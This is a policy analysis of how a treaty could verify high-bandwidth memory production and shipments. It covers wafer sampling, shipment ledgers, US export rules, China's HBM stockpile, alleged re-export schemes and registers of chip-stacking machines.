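Sales figures are even less useful. CXMT's revenue rose sharply in the first quarter, mostly because its average price rose 57%, while its bit shipments rose only 11%. A small error in the price estimate would hide a 2% change in bit shipments. The figures also arrive late. TrendForce published its third-quarter revenue estimates on 1 December. If ordinary output had started to fall short on 1 July, secret stacks would have been leaving the factory for about three months by then, roughly 350,000 in total.

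A maker could also keep its sales steady by selling from stock. Borecraft says that suppliers' inventories have shrunk from about 17 weeks to four, but even four weeks of stock would cover a 2% shortfall in production for nearly four years. Buying memory from another manufacturer would have the same effect, and a maker can have ordinary reasons to do so. Samsung, for example, may outsource some DDR5 production to make room for HBM (Farooqui 2026, *Samsung may outsource DDR5 production to make more expensive HBM*). Inspectors should therefore compare wafers with the bits a factory makes, not the bits the company sells.

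Customer complaints may not reveal a conversion during a shortage, because a maker could take the missing memory from buyers without contracts, who are used to getting less than they ask for. Buyers with contracts would notice missed deliveries. SK hynix has long-term supply agreements with 14 customers, covering more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. Micron said in December 2025 that it couldn't meet demand in any of its markets. In the quarter it reported this autumn, its client business shipped less memory than before while margins on consumer memory reached 88%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.

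A much larger diversion would probably be noticed. If CXMT secretly used a fifth of its wafers for HBM, about 2% of the world's DRAM supply would disappear from the market, and analysts who count its wafers and shipments would see a large gap between the two. But by then CXMT would already be making more than a million secret stacks a month.

### When ordinary DRAM earns more

A wafer of HBM holds about a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, so HBM has to sell for about three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue. In late 2025 Micron fixed the price and volume of all the HBM it would sell in 2026. Ordinary DRAM prices then nearly doubled in a quarter. If the two wafers had brought in the same revenue at the end of 2025, the HBM wafer would have brought in only about half as much as the ordinary one by the end of March.

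By July, Samsung and SK hynix were reportedly using their flexible capacity for server DDR5 and other ordinary memory while still making the HBM they had promised (Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*). CXMT had a stronger incentive to favor ordinary memory, since its operating margins reached about 70% in the first quarter with almost no HBM. Wang and colleagues think CXMT's HBM would earn very little at current yields.

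This economic deterrent has already weakened. Samsung expected its HBM4 sales to more than triple in the third quarter (Chen, 2026, *Samsung sees tripled HBM4 sales in 3Q26*). At the end of September, Micron said it had sold most of its 2027 HBM at much higher prices and expected the profit gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow (박, 2026, *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*). TrendForce forecasts that fourth-quarter prices will rise 10% to 15% for ordinary DRAM and 15% to 20% for all DRAM including HBM, which implies that HBM prices are now rising faster.

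Higher profits from ordinary DRAM would only weakly deter a state that wants accelerators from moving production to HBM. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's revenue to exceed $50 billion in 2026, so giving up 2% of its output would cost about $1 billion a year in lost sales. The diverted wafers would supply memory for about 177,000 accelerators before packaging losses, at a cost of roughly $5,700 each. State investors will hold well over 30% of CXMT even after its stock market listing, and Wang and colleagues already assume that official pressure will move wafers to HBM despite the lower profit. *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026) reports that higher profits from the shortage have also given CXMT more resources to expand into HBM.

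Profitability is more useful for interpreting other evidence. When ordinary DRAM is more profitable than HBM, a maker has no obvious commercial reason to install undeclared TSV machines. When HBM is more profitable, many conversions will be innocent, and inspectors should expect more false alarms.

### Signs of a conversion and their innocent explanations

Every sign that a monitor could look for also occurs in honest factories. The table gives the most useful ones.

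| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| New TSV machines, or old ones running longer | Declared HBM is growing, or the machines are making interposers | Compare machine logs with declared HBM wafers |
| Shipments of very thin wafers | Makers also thin wafers for compact phone memory | Look for TSVs on sampled wafers |
| More test time per wafer | A new process, or a yield problem | Retest sampled dies and compare the yield |
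| Fewer bits per wafer started | A process change, or more declared HBM | Compare wafer starts, yields and die sizes for each product |
| New orders for stacking or packaging | The maker is outsourcing ordinary memory, or a contractor is replacing a lost customer | Trace the wafers to the contractor |

Missing bits will probably cause the most false alarms, because manufacturers often change their lines. Samsung, for example, has closed an old fab at Hwaseong that made NAND flash (storage memory) and removed the equipment. It is expanding DRAM production on the same campus. *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines* (Chen, 2026) reports that general-purpose DRAM capacity there is expected to rise 15% by the end of 2026. During such a change, output per machine and per wafer can shift by far more than 2% for legitimate reasons.

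Shipments of thinned wafers are a better sign, but inspectors have to be close to the factory to see them. Only a street or a wall separates CXMT's fab in Hefei from two packaging and testing companies, one of which, Xinfeng, gets more than 99% of its revenue from CXMT. Wafers could move from the fab to either company without appearing in any customs or freight record, so the inspected site would have to include both companies.

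TSVs are the strongest sign that a DRAM line has been converted to HBM. Low output or a long test can have many causes, but a DRAM wafer with TSVs is almost certainly intended for stacking. Some server memory modules also use stacked DRAM with TSVs, so TSVs alone don't prove that a line is making HBM. Inspectors would have to check the die's design for HBM's much larger number of data connections.

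### Which fabs to declare

Inspecting only declared HBM lines is not enough. At CXMT, those lines would account for less than 9% of wafer starts at the end of 2026, leaving the other 320,000 wafers a month unexamined. A treaty should require states to declare every DRAM fab that could make dies for HBM, including fabs with no TSV machines.

The definition can't be limited to the newest processes. CXMT makes most of its DRAM on a process that Wang and colleagues compare to the 1z generation, which SK hynix used for the DDR4 and HBM3 dies discussed above. The definition would probably cover smaller makers too. Nanya of Taiwan, which concentrates on ordinary DRAM, has moved a fab with capacity for about 60,000 wafers a month to newer processes, according to TrendForce.

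Full accounting at all these fabs would be expensive because Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and CXMT should together be able to start about 2.05 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2026. The makers would also object to revealing their yields and product plans for markets unrelated to AI.

Sampling wafers would be much cheaper. If 2% of a fab's wafers carry HBM dies, inspectors who examine 149 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A photograph of the die layout would be enough, so they would not need to measure yield or test any dies. The photograph would identify HBM dies even if the TSVs were going to be added elsewhere, because the design has to leave room for them. If only 89 of 350,000 wafers carried HBM dies, inspectors would need to examine nearly 12,000 a month to have the same chance of finding one, which would require an automatic camera on the production line.

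Inspectors have to sample from all the wafers in the fab, not just those the company offers for inspection. They could choose wafer numbers from the machine logs and ask to see those wafers before they leave the cleanroom. As with declared HBM, they would have to check the logs against purchases, in this case of blank wafers.

How often inspectors visit a fab could depend on how quickly it could convert to HBM. If neither the fab nor a nearby contractor has TSV machines, the first stacks would be about a year away, so inspectors visiting every three months would have time to see the machines arrive. A fab that already has them could switch by changing masks, so it needs seals on the idle machines and monthly wafer sampling.

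## Using memory makers' shipment and customer records

Wafer sampling can show that a factory makes HBM, but not who receives the stacks. Memory makers, distributors, carriers and customs offices already record this to trace faults, collect payment and charge duty. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, which provides a real case for testing how much can be learned from these records.

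### Which records exist and who holds them

Buyers order HBM far in advance. SK hynix has sold out its HBM through 2029, according to a November 2026 news roundup listed in TechInsights' *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C*. A maker with such commitments has to plan how many stacks each customer will get. A large undeclared buyer would either appear in that plan under some name or take stacks contracted to another customer.

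| Record | Who holds it | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply contracts and allocation plans | Memory maker and customer | Orders too large for a buyer's declared production | Exposes customers' launch plans |
| Lot and serial numbers | Memory maker | Which shipment a stack came from | The trail ends at the first buyer unless later holders also keep records |
| Bills of lading and delivery logs | Carriers and warehouses | Goods that went somewhere other than the address on the invoice | Easy to forge |
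| Customs entries | Governments | Cross-border shipments missing from a company's books | Nothing on sales within a country |
| Sales figures | Distributors | Sudden surges | Totals don't identify the product |

By default, customs entries don't distinguish HBM from other memory chips, because the international tariff system puts all memory chips under one six-digit code. The United States requires invoices for controlled HBM to state its export classification, and a Census Bureau notice, *New BIS License Type C71* (2024), created a separate filing code for HBM shipped under one exception to the controls. But US export filings cover only goods leaving the United States, and two of the three big HBM makers are South Korean, so a treaty would need a similar label in Korean customs data.

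Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how an auditor could pick accelerators at random and trace each one through contracts, shipping manifests and carrier tracking data to the receiving site's log. They rate the method's effectiveness as low, because companies can forge documents and hide behind intermediaries. The method should work better for memory, because most stacks should go from one of a few makers to one of a few dozen packaging plants, whereas accelerators may pass through a large and scattered network of resellers.

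### The US rule of December 2024

The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), identifies HBM by its memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB a second ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimetres

The control applies to memory with a bandwidth density above 2. An HBM4 stack with the standard bandwidth and the dimensions given earlier scores about 14.5 (2,048 ÷ 140.8). BIS, the bureau that runs US export controls, wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. It used density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have missed accelerators built with a larger number of smaller stacks. The definition also covers memory that doesn't follow the industry's HBM standard. A treaty could use it for that reason, since Huawei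 has announced its own "proprietary" HBM.

The rule has a licence exception that lets sellers ship HBM scoring between 2 and 3.3 without an individual licence if they meet strict conditions. According to CSIS, the exception was meant to keep HBM2 available for uses other than AI. Other accounts of the rule give different limits. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* puts the threshold for the controls at 3.3, which is the ceiling for the exception, and Patel and colleagues describe the controls as covering anything more advanced than HBM2E.

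For everything else, a seller needs a licence to ship to China, Macau or about two dozen other countries. BIS refuses by default unless both the recipient and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters outside those countries. Shipments to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too. Samsung and SK hynix fall under the rule because they make their memory with US equipment.

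The rule had two gaps that matter for a treaty. It took effect on 2 December 2024, but sellers didn't have to comply with the HBM controls until 31 December. BIS also left out memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing, reasoning that its existing controls on accelerators were enough. But those controls depend on processing power, so a package with plenty of HBM and a weak processor could escape both the accelerator controls and the HBM controls.

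### The stockpile

China acquired about 13 million foreign stacks, but sources disagree about how many came from Samsung. Patel and colleagues give the more detailed breakdown:

Samsung, shipped directly: 7 million in December 2024 + 4.4 million at other times = 11.4 million

All sources: 11.4 million + 1.6 million from other suppliers and routes = 13 million

AI Frontiers attributes all 13 million stacks to Samsung, made up of 7 million in December and 6 million that Huawei and Baidu had bought before. The 6 million equals the 4.4 million and 1.6 million combined, so AI Frontiers probably counted the other suppliers' stacks as Samsung's. An earlier SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), also gave the total of 13 million and named only Samsung as a supplier. The figure of 11.4 million for Samsung is more convincing because it is later and because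 SK hynix memory has since been found in Huawei's accelerators. Some of the remaining 1.6 million may still be Samsung memory that arrived indirectly, so Samsung's share was at least 88%. All these figures may come from SemiAnalysis, in which case their agreement on the total does not independently confirm it.

Selling the 7 million stacks in December was legal, and the records would have shown the surge immediately. Even if Samsung had shipped all the other 4.4 million in the preceding nine months, it would have averaged less than 500,000 a month, and December's shipments were 14 times that average.

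Samsung's production records should have given a much earlier warning. An HBM wafer takes more than two quarters to become finished stacks, so Samsung must have started the wafers for December's shipments by about the middle of 2024. At eight dies per stack, and with the 550 dies per wafer and 65% overall yield used earlier for an experienced maker, 7 million stacks take about 157,000 wafers:

7,000,000 × 8 ÷ (550 × 0.65) ≈ 157,000

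Samsung's expected HBM capacity that year was at least 120,000 wafers a month. December's shipments therefore probably exceeded a month of its HBM output, so Samsung must have had many stacks in storage or nearly finished when BIS announced the rule. Patel and colleagues say Samsung had failed to win orders from Western accelerator designers and sold to Chinese customers instead. A monitor who could see Samsung's inventory and orders in the autumn of 2024 would have found millions of stacks with few likely buyers outside China.

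The buyers also had enough warning of the ban to order memory and have it made and shipped. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel says that the US government signalled the ban for nine months.

A surge in orders can have causes other than hoarding before a ban. In March 2025, SK hynix said that some customers had brought orders forward to avoid possible US tariffs (Fidelity, *SK Hynix says some customers brought forward orders ahead of US tariffs*). A monitor would have to ask what the buyer planned to build, and the invoice might not name the real buyer. TrendForce reports that CSIS has suggested much of Huawei's stockpile may have come from Samsung through shell companies.

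### Alleged re-export through a distributor

In April 2025 Patel, Nishball and Xie alleged that Samsung memory was still reaching China. By their account, CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, supplied HBM2E to Faraday, a chip design company. Faraday then had the memory packaged with a cheap, simple processor and shipped the packages to China, where buyers could remove the memory. The authors said the shipments were technically allowed because the processors were too weak to fall under the controls on accelerators, but objected that the processors served no purpose except to carry the memory.

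The main public evidence was CoAsia's revenue, which rose sharply from the start of 2025, just after the controls began to apply. Companies listed in Taiwan publish their revenue every month, so anyone could have noticed. But Patel and colleagues say they raised the matter privately in late January, before January's figures would normally have come out, so they probably had another lead. The revenue figures alone couldn't prove what CoAsia had sold, because higher prices or a large order for something else can also raise a distributor's revenue.

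Revenue also shows only large flows. AI Frontiers values the 7 million stacks from December at more than $1 billion, or at least $143 each. At that price, selling 1,500 stacks, the smaller detection goal, would add about $215,000 to a distributor's sales, too little to notice. Selling 1.5 million stacks, the larger goal, would add about $215 million, which would stand out at all but the largest distributors.

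By September 2025 the revenue of both companies had returned to normal, and Patel and colleagues concluded that the trade had stopped, though they said HBM might be reaching China in other ways. A fall in revenue is weaker evidence that a trade has stopped than a rise is that one has started, because the business could have moved to a private company that publishes no figures. The partly assembled modules that Wang and colleagues described in 2026 suggest that the method may have stayed in use after this case.

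AI Frontiers suggests that BIS warn chipmakers and packaging contractors to watch for orders in which the memory would be easy to remove. It also recommends rewards for whistleblowers. Engineers at the packaging plant would be well placed to notice such an order, because they would see an expensive memory stack placed next to a processor that could hardly use it.

### What the Ascend 910C contained

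Inspectors can also take a finished accelerator and trace its parts back to their suppliers. TechInsights (2025), a firm that takes chips apart to study them, announced in August 2025 that it had obtained Huawei's Ascend 910C and finished a first analysis. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported in October that TechInsights had found TSMC logic dies and older-generation HBM from Samsung and SK hynix in multiple samples.

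The teardown confirmed that Huawei was using foreign memory but did not show when or how Huawei got it. The older HBM could have come from the stockpile, which China bought legally, or from the alleged trade through Taiwan, which involved HBM2E.

According to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, TSMC said that the die in Huawei's 910C was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer one, and that it had since stopped making and selling them. Someone with access to TSMC's lot records could check this. Memory lot numbers would similarly let inspectors tell stacks sold before 31 December 2024 from those sold later, if the markings survived packaging or if inspectors could read an identity from the silicon, which a later section covers.

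### Rules and prosecutions since then

BIS issued another rule in January 2025 to tighten checks by logic fabs and packaging contractors. Avellar and Grunewald report that it requires fabs to send BIS quarterly reports on certain chip designers they supply. A treaty could require similar reports from memory makers. The rule also treats HBM as a warning sign. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that the transistor limit for some packaged chips will rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, but only for chips without HBM. A transistor limit still does little to restrict memory mounted beside a very simple processor.

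In June 2025, Taiwan added 601 organisations, including Huawei and SMIC, to its export control list, so Taiwanese firms now need a licence to ship to them (Li, 2025, *Weekly news roundup*). The licence requirement helps only if the shipping papers name the real customer.

In January 2026 the United States began considering some licences to sell advanced accelerators to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the limits for these chips as a processing power score below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. Nvidia's H200 is among the chips the change opened to Chinese buyers. HBM can therefore enter China legally in licensed accelerators, although loose stacks remain restricted, so a ledger has to include the stacks in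 imported accelerators as well as loose ones.

Two criminal cases in 2026 involve servers rather than loose memory, but they show how records can fail. In the United States, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro pleaded not guilty in April to charges of helping to divert billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. Prosecutors say the servers went through a company in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald report that, according to the indictment, the defendants deceived inspectors by putting manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on replica servers that didn't work, to stand in for real ones already in China.

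Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including staff of Nvidia and Super Micro (PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*). They allege that the group used forged documents and fake inspections to export 130 servers with Nvidia B300 accelerators to China through Japan and Indonesia (OECD's *Nvidia and Supermicro Executives Charged in AI Chip Smuggling Scheme to China*, 2026). If each server had eight accelerators and each accelerator had eight stacks, the shipment contained about 8,300 stacks, more than five times the smaller detection goal.

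### A ledger for memory stacks

The US rule already provides for a limited record of HBM sales, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*. The exception lets sellers ship less advanced HBM without an individual licence. The chip's designer must buy the stacks directly from the seller, who must send them straight to the packaging site, so sales to distributors don't qualify.

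If a US or allied company runs the packaging site, it confirms in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent the chips to the named designer. Any other site must return the finished chips to the seller, who counts the stacks in them and compares the total with the number shipped. If the two numbers differ by more than 1%, the seller must stop shipping until it finds out why. If it can't, it must report the difference to BIS within 60 days.

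A treaty would need a limit tighter than 1%. On a shipment of a million stacks, 1% is 10,000, nearly seven times the smaller detection goal. But even a 1% limit would be hard for honest plants to meet, because the count includes only stacks in finished chips. A plant with a 97% packaging yield would lose 3% of its stacks in failed packages and exceed the limit on nearly every shipment. The seller would then have to accept the plant's explanation that the missing stacks were scrap. If inspectors could count the scrap, as proposed earlier, a treaty ledger could require every stack to be accounted for.

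The table applies five possible elements of such a ledger to China's purchases.

| Element | What it would have caught | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | Whatever remained of the 13 million stacks | Stacks in undeclared warehouses |
| Serial-numbered transfers | The December surge, and stacks that a distributor passed on | Stacks that a maker never entered |
| End-user confirmation | Shell companies, and processors with no plausible use | A buyer and seller who lied together |
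| Random teardowns | Accelerators with memory that had no record | Small leaks |
| No notice period | Up to 7 million stacks | Most of the other 6 million |

**Opening inventory.** No one can tell from public figures how much of the stockpile was left at any time. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make 653,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025, which would use about 5.2 million stacks. Other Ascends, other companies' chips and packaging losses may have used up the other 7.8 million, but some could still be in a warehouse. A state joining a treaty would have to declare its stacks and let inspectors count them. Inspectors could check the declaration against an upper limit based on the three big makers' past sales, as long as they could also see where distributors had resold the memory.

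**Serial-numbered transfers.** Matching shipments with receipts, as described earlier, would also cover distributors, and the last entry for each stack would give the serial number of the accelerator containing it. In the alleged Taiwanese case, the ledger would have shown Samsung's stacks going into a series of simple processors that then went to China. Inspectors could flag such products by comparing processing power with memory. An H100 performs about 200 trillion 16-bit operations a second for each stack. A product with a much lower ratio could be legitimate, because some specialised chips need a lot of memory and little arithmetic, but its maker should be able to name customers who use it.

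**End-user confirmation.** Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters search company filings for hidden owners before they sell. They rate this as moderately effective but note that it can't reveal what a customer does after the sale. The buyer should therefore also have to show inspectors the finished accelerators within a few months. A shell company could still order memory, but it would have no accelerators to show the inspectors.

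**Random teardowns.** Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central register of chips and ask owners to ship particular ones to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. The same method would suit a memory ledger, with chips going to a neutral laboratory instead of an embassy. The laboratory could check each accelerator's stacks against the ledger and take a few apart. If 10% of a country's accelerators contained undeclared memory, 29 random samples would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors would also have to choose some accelerators themselves during visits to data centres, because a cheat wouldn't register illicit ones.

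AI Frontiers recommends introducing future export controls with as little warning as possible, even if that loses some support from allies. A treaty can't do this because its members have to negotiate it and probably ratify it in public, but it could count past shipments. If a treaty signed in 2028 counted every memory stack shipped since the start of 2027 against the buyer's limit, hoarding during the talks would bring no advantage. This is possible only because memory makers keep sales records, so negotiators should first ask them to preserve those records.

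### Keeping prices and plans confidential

Memory makers and their customers would resist a ledger that showed their plans to competitors or rival governments. A treaty body doesn't need most of that information to follow a stack. It needs the serial number, memory type, sender, receiving site and date, but not the price.

The receiving site would usually be a packaging plant that serves several customers, so the record wouldn't show how many stacks were for each one. Inspectors would have to trace a stack further to learn which customer it was for.

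Companies could disguise the serial numbers as well. The maker and the receiving site would agree on a secret key, and each would combine it with a stack's serial number to compute a code. The same number and key always produce the same code, but nobody without the key can work back to the number. Serial numbers follow patterns, so if the codes didn't depend on a key, a competitor could compute them for all the likely numbers and look for matches.

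Both companies would send their codes to the treaty body, whose computers would remove matching pairs. Inspectors would then ask for the real serial numbers of all unmatched stacks, and of a small random sample of the rest, to check that the stacks exist. The number of codes would still reveal how much memory each plant receives, so the treaty body would have to keep those totals as confidential as its other plant-level figures.

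Contracts and allocation plans are more sensitive, because they show what customers intend to build years from now. Makers could keep these documents on site and give the treaty body a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. If a suspicious shipment led to an investigation, inspectors could read the contract at the maker's office and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had rewritten it, though they couldn't tell from this check whether the contract had been false from the start.

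Prices could still help detect unrecorded sales of stacks. An accounting firm could compare a maker's HBM revenue with its invoices and declared shipments, and tell the treaty body only whether the figures matched. Tax authorities and shareholders already give listed companies reasons to record revenue accurately, so a maker that left stacks out of its records would also have to conceal the payments for them.

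That check is weaker when memory moves without an ordinary sale. Samsung makes HBM and also packages chips, so it can move stacks between its own divisions. A state that wanted undeclared accelerators could tell a domestic memory maker to supply HBM free of charge. If CXMT supplied a Chinese packaging plant this way, there would be no customs entry and perhaps no payment to trace, and inspectors would have to rely on their own counts at both plants.

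## Tracking the machines that stack and bond chips

A memory maker needs machines to stack HBM dies, even if its HBM leaves no sales records. Most of these machines come from a few companies in Japan, South Korea, Europe and the United States, which know what they sold and usually where they installed it. A register of the machines, built from these companies' records, could help inspectors find undeclared stacking lines.

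### The machines and their makers

Epoch AI's study of Huawei lists the equipment for stacking chips, the main suppliers, and each tool's status under US export controls. The table below is based on that list but adds thermocompression bonding, which Epoch AI leaves out because its list is about hybrid bonding. The last column follows the text of the December 2024 US rule.

| Step | What the machine does | Main suppliers | Does a sale to an ordinary buyer in China need a US licence? |
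|---|---|---|---|
| TSV etching | Cuts deep, narrow holes in the silicon | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Yes for fast, precise tools, unless they ship from an exempt country such as Japan |
| TSV filling | Lines the holes and fills them with copper | Applied Materials and Lam (US), Tokyo Electron | The rule doesn't name these tools |
| Temporary bonding | Fixes the wafer to a support | EV Group (Austria), SUSS MicroTec (Germany), DISCO (Japan) | No |
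| Thinning | Grinds the wafer to about 50 micrometres | DISCO and Accretech (Japan) | No |
| Dicing | Cuts the wafer into dies | DISCO, Panasonic (Japan), KLA (US) | No |
| Thermocompression bonding | Presses each die onto the stack with heat | Hanmi and SEMES (South Korea), ASMPT (Singapore), Toray and Shinkawa (Japan) | No |
| Hybrid bonding, wafer to wafer | Joins two whole wafers, copper to copper | EV Group | No |
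| Hybrid bonding, die to wafer | Joins tested dies to a wafer, copper to copper | Besi (Netherlands), Applied Materials, ASMPT | No |
| Alignment inspection | Looks for misplaced dies, gaps and particles | KLA and Onto Innovation (US), Camtek (Israel) | Not for checking bonds |

Epoch AI names between one and six key suppliers for each step but gives no market shares. The clearest figure is for thermocompression, where TrendForce reports that Hanmi had 90% of the market for HBM3E bonders in 2025. That share alone gives a concentration index of 8,100, the same as TSMC's share gave for packaging. TrendForce also reports that Hanmi has raised its prices for SK hynix by 25–28%, which suggests that even the largest HBM maker had few alternatives.

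Hanmi's records would not cover every memory maker. It supplies SK hynix and Micron, while Samsung buys from Toray, Shinkawa and its subsidiary SEMES, according to TrendForce. A register would need records from all of these suppliers.

Hybrid bonders matter less for now, because most HBM still uses solder. TrendForce reports that they cost more than 10 billion won each (about $7 million), over twice as much as Hanmi's thermocompression machines. Hanmi began making a thermocompression bonder for HBM4 in July 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Begins Production of 'TC Bonder 4' for HBM4* says the machine can build stacks of up to sixteen layers. Thermocompression has yield problems in taller stacks, so a register should include hybrid bonders before memory makers depend on them.

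### What the export controls cover

The US rule (Federal Register, 2024) requires a licence to send China two kinds of TSV etching machine. One cuts the holes for the vias, and the other removes silicon from the back of the thinned wafer to expose the filled vias. The rule also covers foreign-made machines that contain a chip made with US technology, as nearly all do. But exporters in 33 countries are exempt, according to CSIS. Those countries include Japan but not South Korea, so Tokyo Electron can ship from Japan without a US licence.

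A treaty couldn't simply copy the rule's limits for hole-cutting machines. A machine needs a licence only if it etches more than 7 micrometres a minute, varies in depth by no more than 2% across the wafer, and makes holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. At 7 micrometres a minute, a hole 50 micrometres deep takes about seven minutes. A machine half as fast takes 14 minutes and needs no licence, yet it could still etch about 3,000 wafers a month, ignoring loading time. At the yields expected of CXMT, that is enough for about 50,000 stacks. BIS set the limits to catch machines suited to high-volume production, but a treaty would also have to account for slow ones.

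Epoch AI lists the machines that fill through-silicon vias (TSVs) as controlled, but the export control rule has no entry for filling them with copper. The rule covers tools for depositing cobalt, tungsten, ruthenium and several other materials. Epoch AI may have meant the separate end-use controls, which CSIS says bar US firms from knowingly supplying almost anything to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips.

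BIS controls die bonders and equipment for wafers thinner than 100 micrometres only for anti-terrorism reasons, so most Chinese buyers need no licence. The entry for die bonders is also too broad to reuse, because it includes machines that place dies to within 10 micrometres, while hybrid bonding requires accuracy to a fraction of a micrometre. A treaty could instead define the bonders it covers by their accuracy and their ability to handle dies thinner than 100 micrometres.

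A stricter rule extends the controls to foreign bonders and thinning machines bound for certain Chinese organisations on the Entity List. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* counted sixteen such organisations at first, including the memory firm XMC. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on where it is headquartered and where it ships from. A Singaporean company shipping a bonder from Singapore needs one, but a South Korean company shipping the same bonder from South Korea appears not to. AI Frontiers reports that CXMT, the largest Chinese HBM maker, was not on the Entity List in February 2026.

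Hanmi Semiconductor, which dominates bonder supply, may have gone further than the rule required. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (May 2025) relayed an unconfirmed report from EE Times China that the company had told its Chinese customers it would stop shipping bonders. Any such halt would be voluntary, and Hanmi could reverse it without telling anyone.

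### How a supplier register would work

A supplier would enter in a register the serial number, model, buyer and address of each machine it had sold. Inspectors would visit to check that the machine was there. The register would be small compared with a ledger of memory stacks. Hanmi planned to raise its capacity from 264 bonders a year to 420, according to TrendForce. Ten years of production at the higher rate would add 4,200 entries, whereas memory makers produce tens of millions of stacks a year.

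The owner would have to report every move in advance. US law leaves a gap when a company exports a machine to a warehouse and later moves it to the factory that was always its intended user. According to the Federal Register, this second move is not a transfer and needs no licence. A treaty register should record both addresses and the date of the move.

Buyers may also lie about who they are. People in the industry told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and YMTC, the Chinese storage-memory maker that controls XMC, had used networks of shell companies and partner firms to get US equipment. The warning signs that BIS gives exporters would help suppliers spot such buyers. One is an order from a distributor with no factory, because the supplier usually installs or customises these machines for the user. Another is a new customer whose senior managers or lead engineers also work for a restricted company.

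Service visits are a good way to keep the register accurate. A supplier's engineer who comes to repair a bonder can read its serial number and see which machines are next to it. BIS already tells suppliers to treat a service request as suspicious if the machine's licence history is unclear or if someone has altered the machine for more advanced work. Under a treaty, the engineer would report these cases to inspectors.

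Orders for spare parts give a rougher indication of use. Grinding wheels and dicing blades wear down as a factory thins and cuts wafers, so a plant that says its grinders are idle shouldn't be buying many wheels. But the buyer could stockpile parts or take them from other machines.

Software gives the supplier more control, because some equipment needs a digital key to run. The December 2024 rule treats a key like the machine it unlocks, so if the machine needs a licence, a new key does too, even for a customer who had an earlier key. A treaty could require bonders to use keys that expire every few months. The supplier would renew a key only after receiving the machine's log. A state could try to bypass the lock, so inspectors would still need to examine the machine.

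The most useful entry in the log would be the number of dies the bonder placed. To produce 505,000 working eight-die stacks a month at a 70% stacking yield, CXMT would have to start about 721,000 stacks and place 5.8 million DRAM dies. Inspectors could compare the logged number with the number of dies that left wafer testing and the number of base dies used.

Some proposed US policy would make the register harder to run. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would press allied governments to require licences for exports to certain Chinese facilities and for servicing equipment there, and to refuse those licences. Its sponsors' summary, from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), names Huawei, SMIC and YMTC among the companies affected. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) reports that the bill was still before Congress on 22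 July. A servicing ban would degrade China's machines over time, but it would also keep out the engineers who know where the machines are. If a treaty came later, suppliers' records of those facilities could be years out of date.

### How many stacks a bonder can make

A count of bonders sets an upper limit on the number of stacks a factory can build:

stacks a month = bonders × dies per hour × hours × stacking yield ÷ dies per stack

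SemiAnalysis puts the speed of an advanced thermocompression bonder at 500 to 1,000 dies an hour and its price at about $1.25 million. This is an older figure for such machines in general, not for HBM bonders in particular. For one bonder running nonstop for a 30-day month, with eight DRAM dies per stack and a 70% stacking yield, the upper limit is:

1 × 1,000 × 720 × 0.70 ÷ 8 = 63,000 stacks a month

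The table compares that with a machine at the lower end of SemiAnalysis's range and one running a tenth as fast. The two targets are the strict and loose detection goals used earlier.

| Dies an hour | Working stacks per bonder a month | Time for one bonder to make 1,500 | Bonders needed to make 1.5 million in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63,000 | 17 hours | 2 |
| 500 | 31,500 | 34 hours | 4 |
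| 50 | 3,150 | 14 days | 40 |

At these speeds, a single missing bonder would defeat the strict goal within days, and a small room of them could defeat the loose one. Even a slow, old bonder that no commercial memory maker would want could supply the smaller training run in two weeks.

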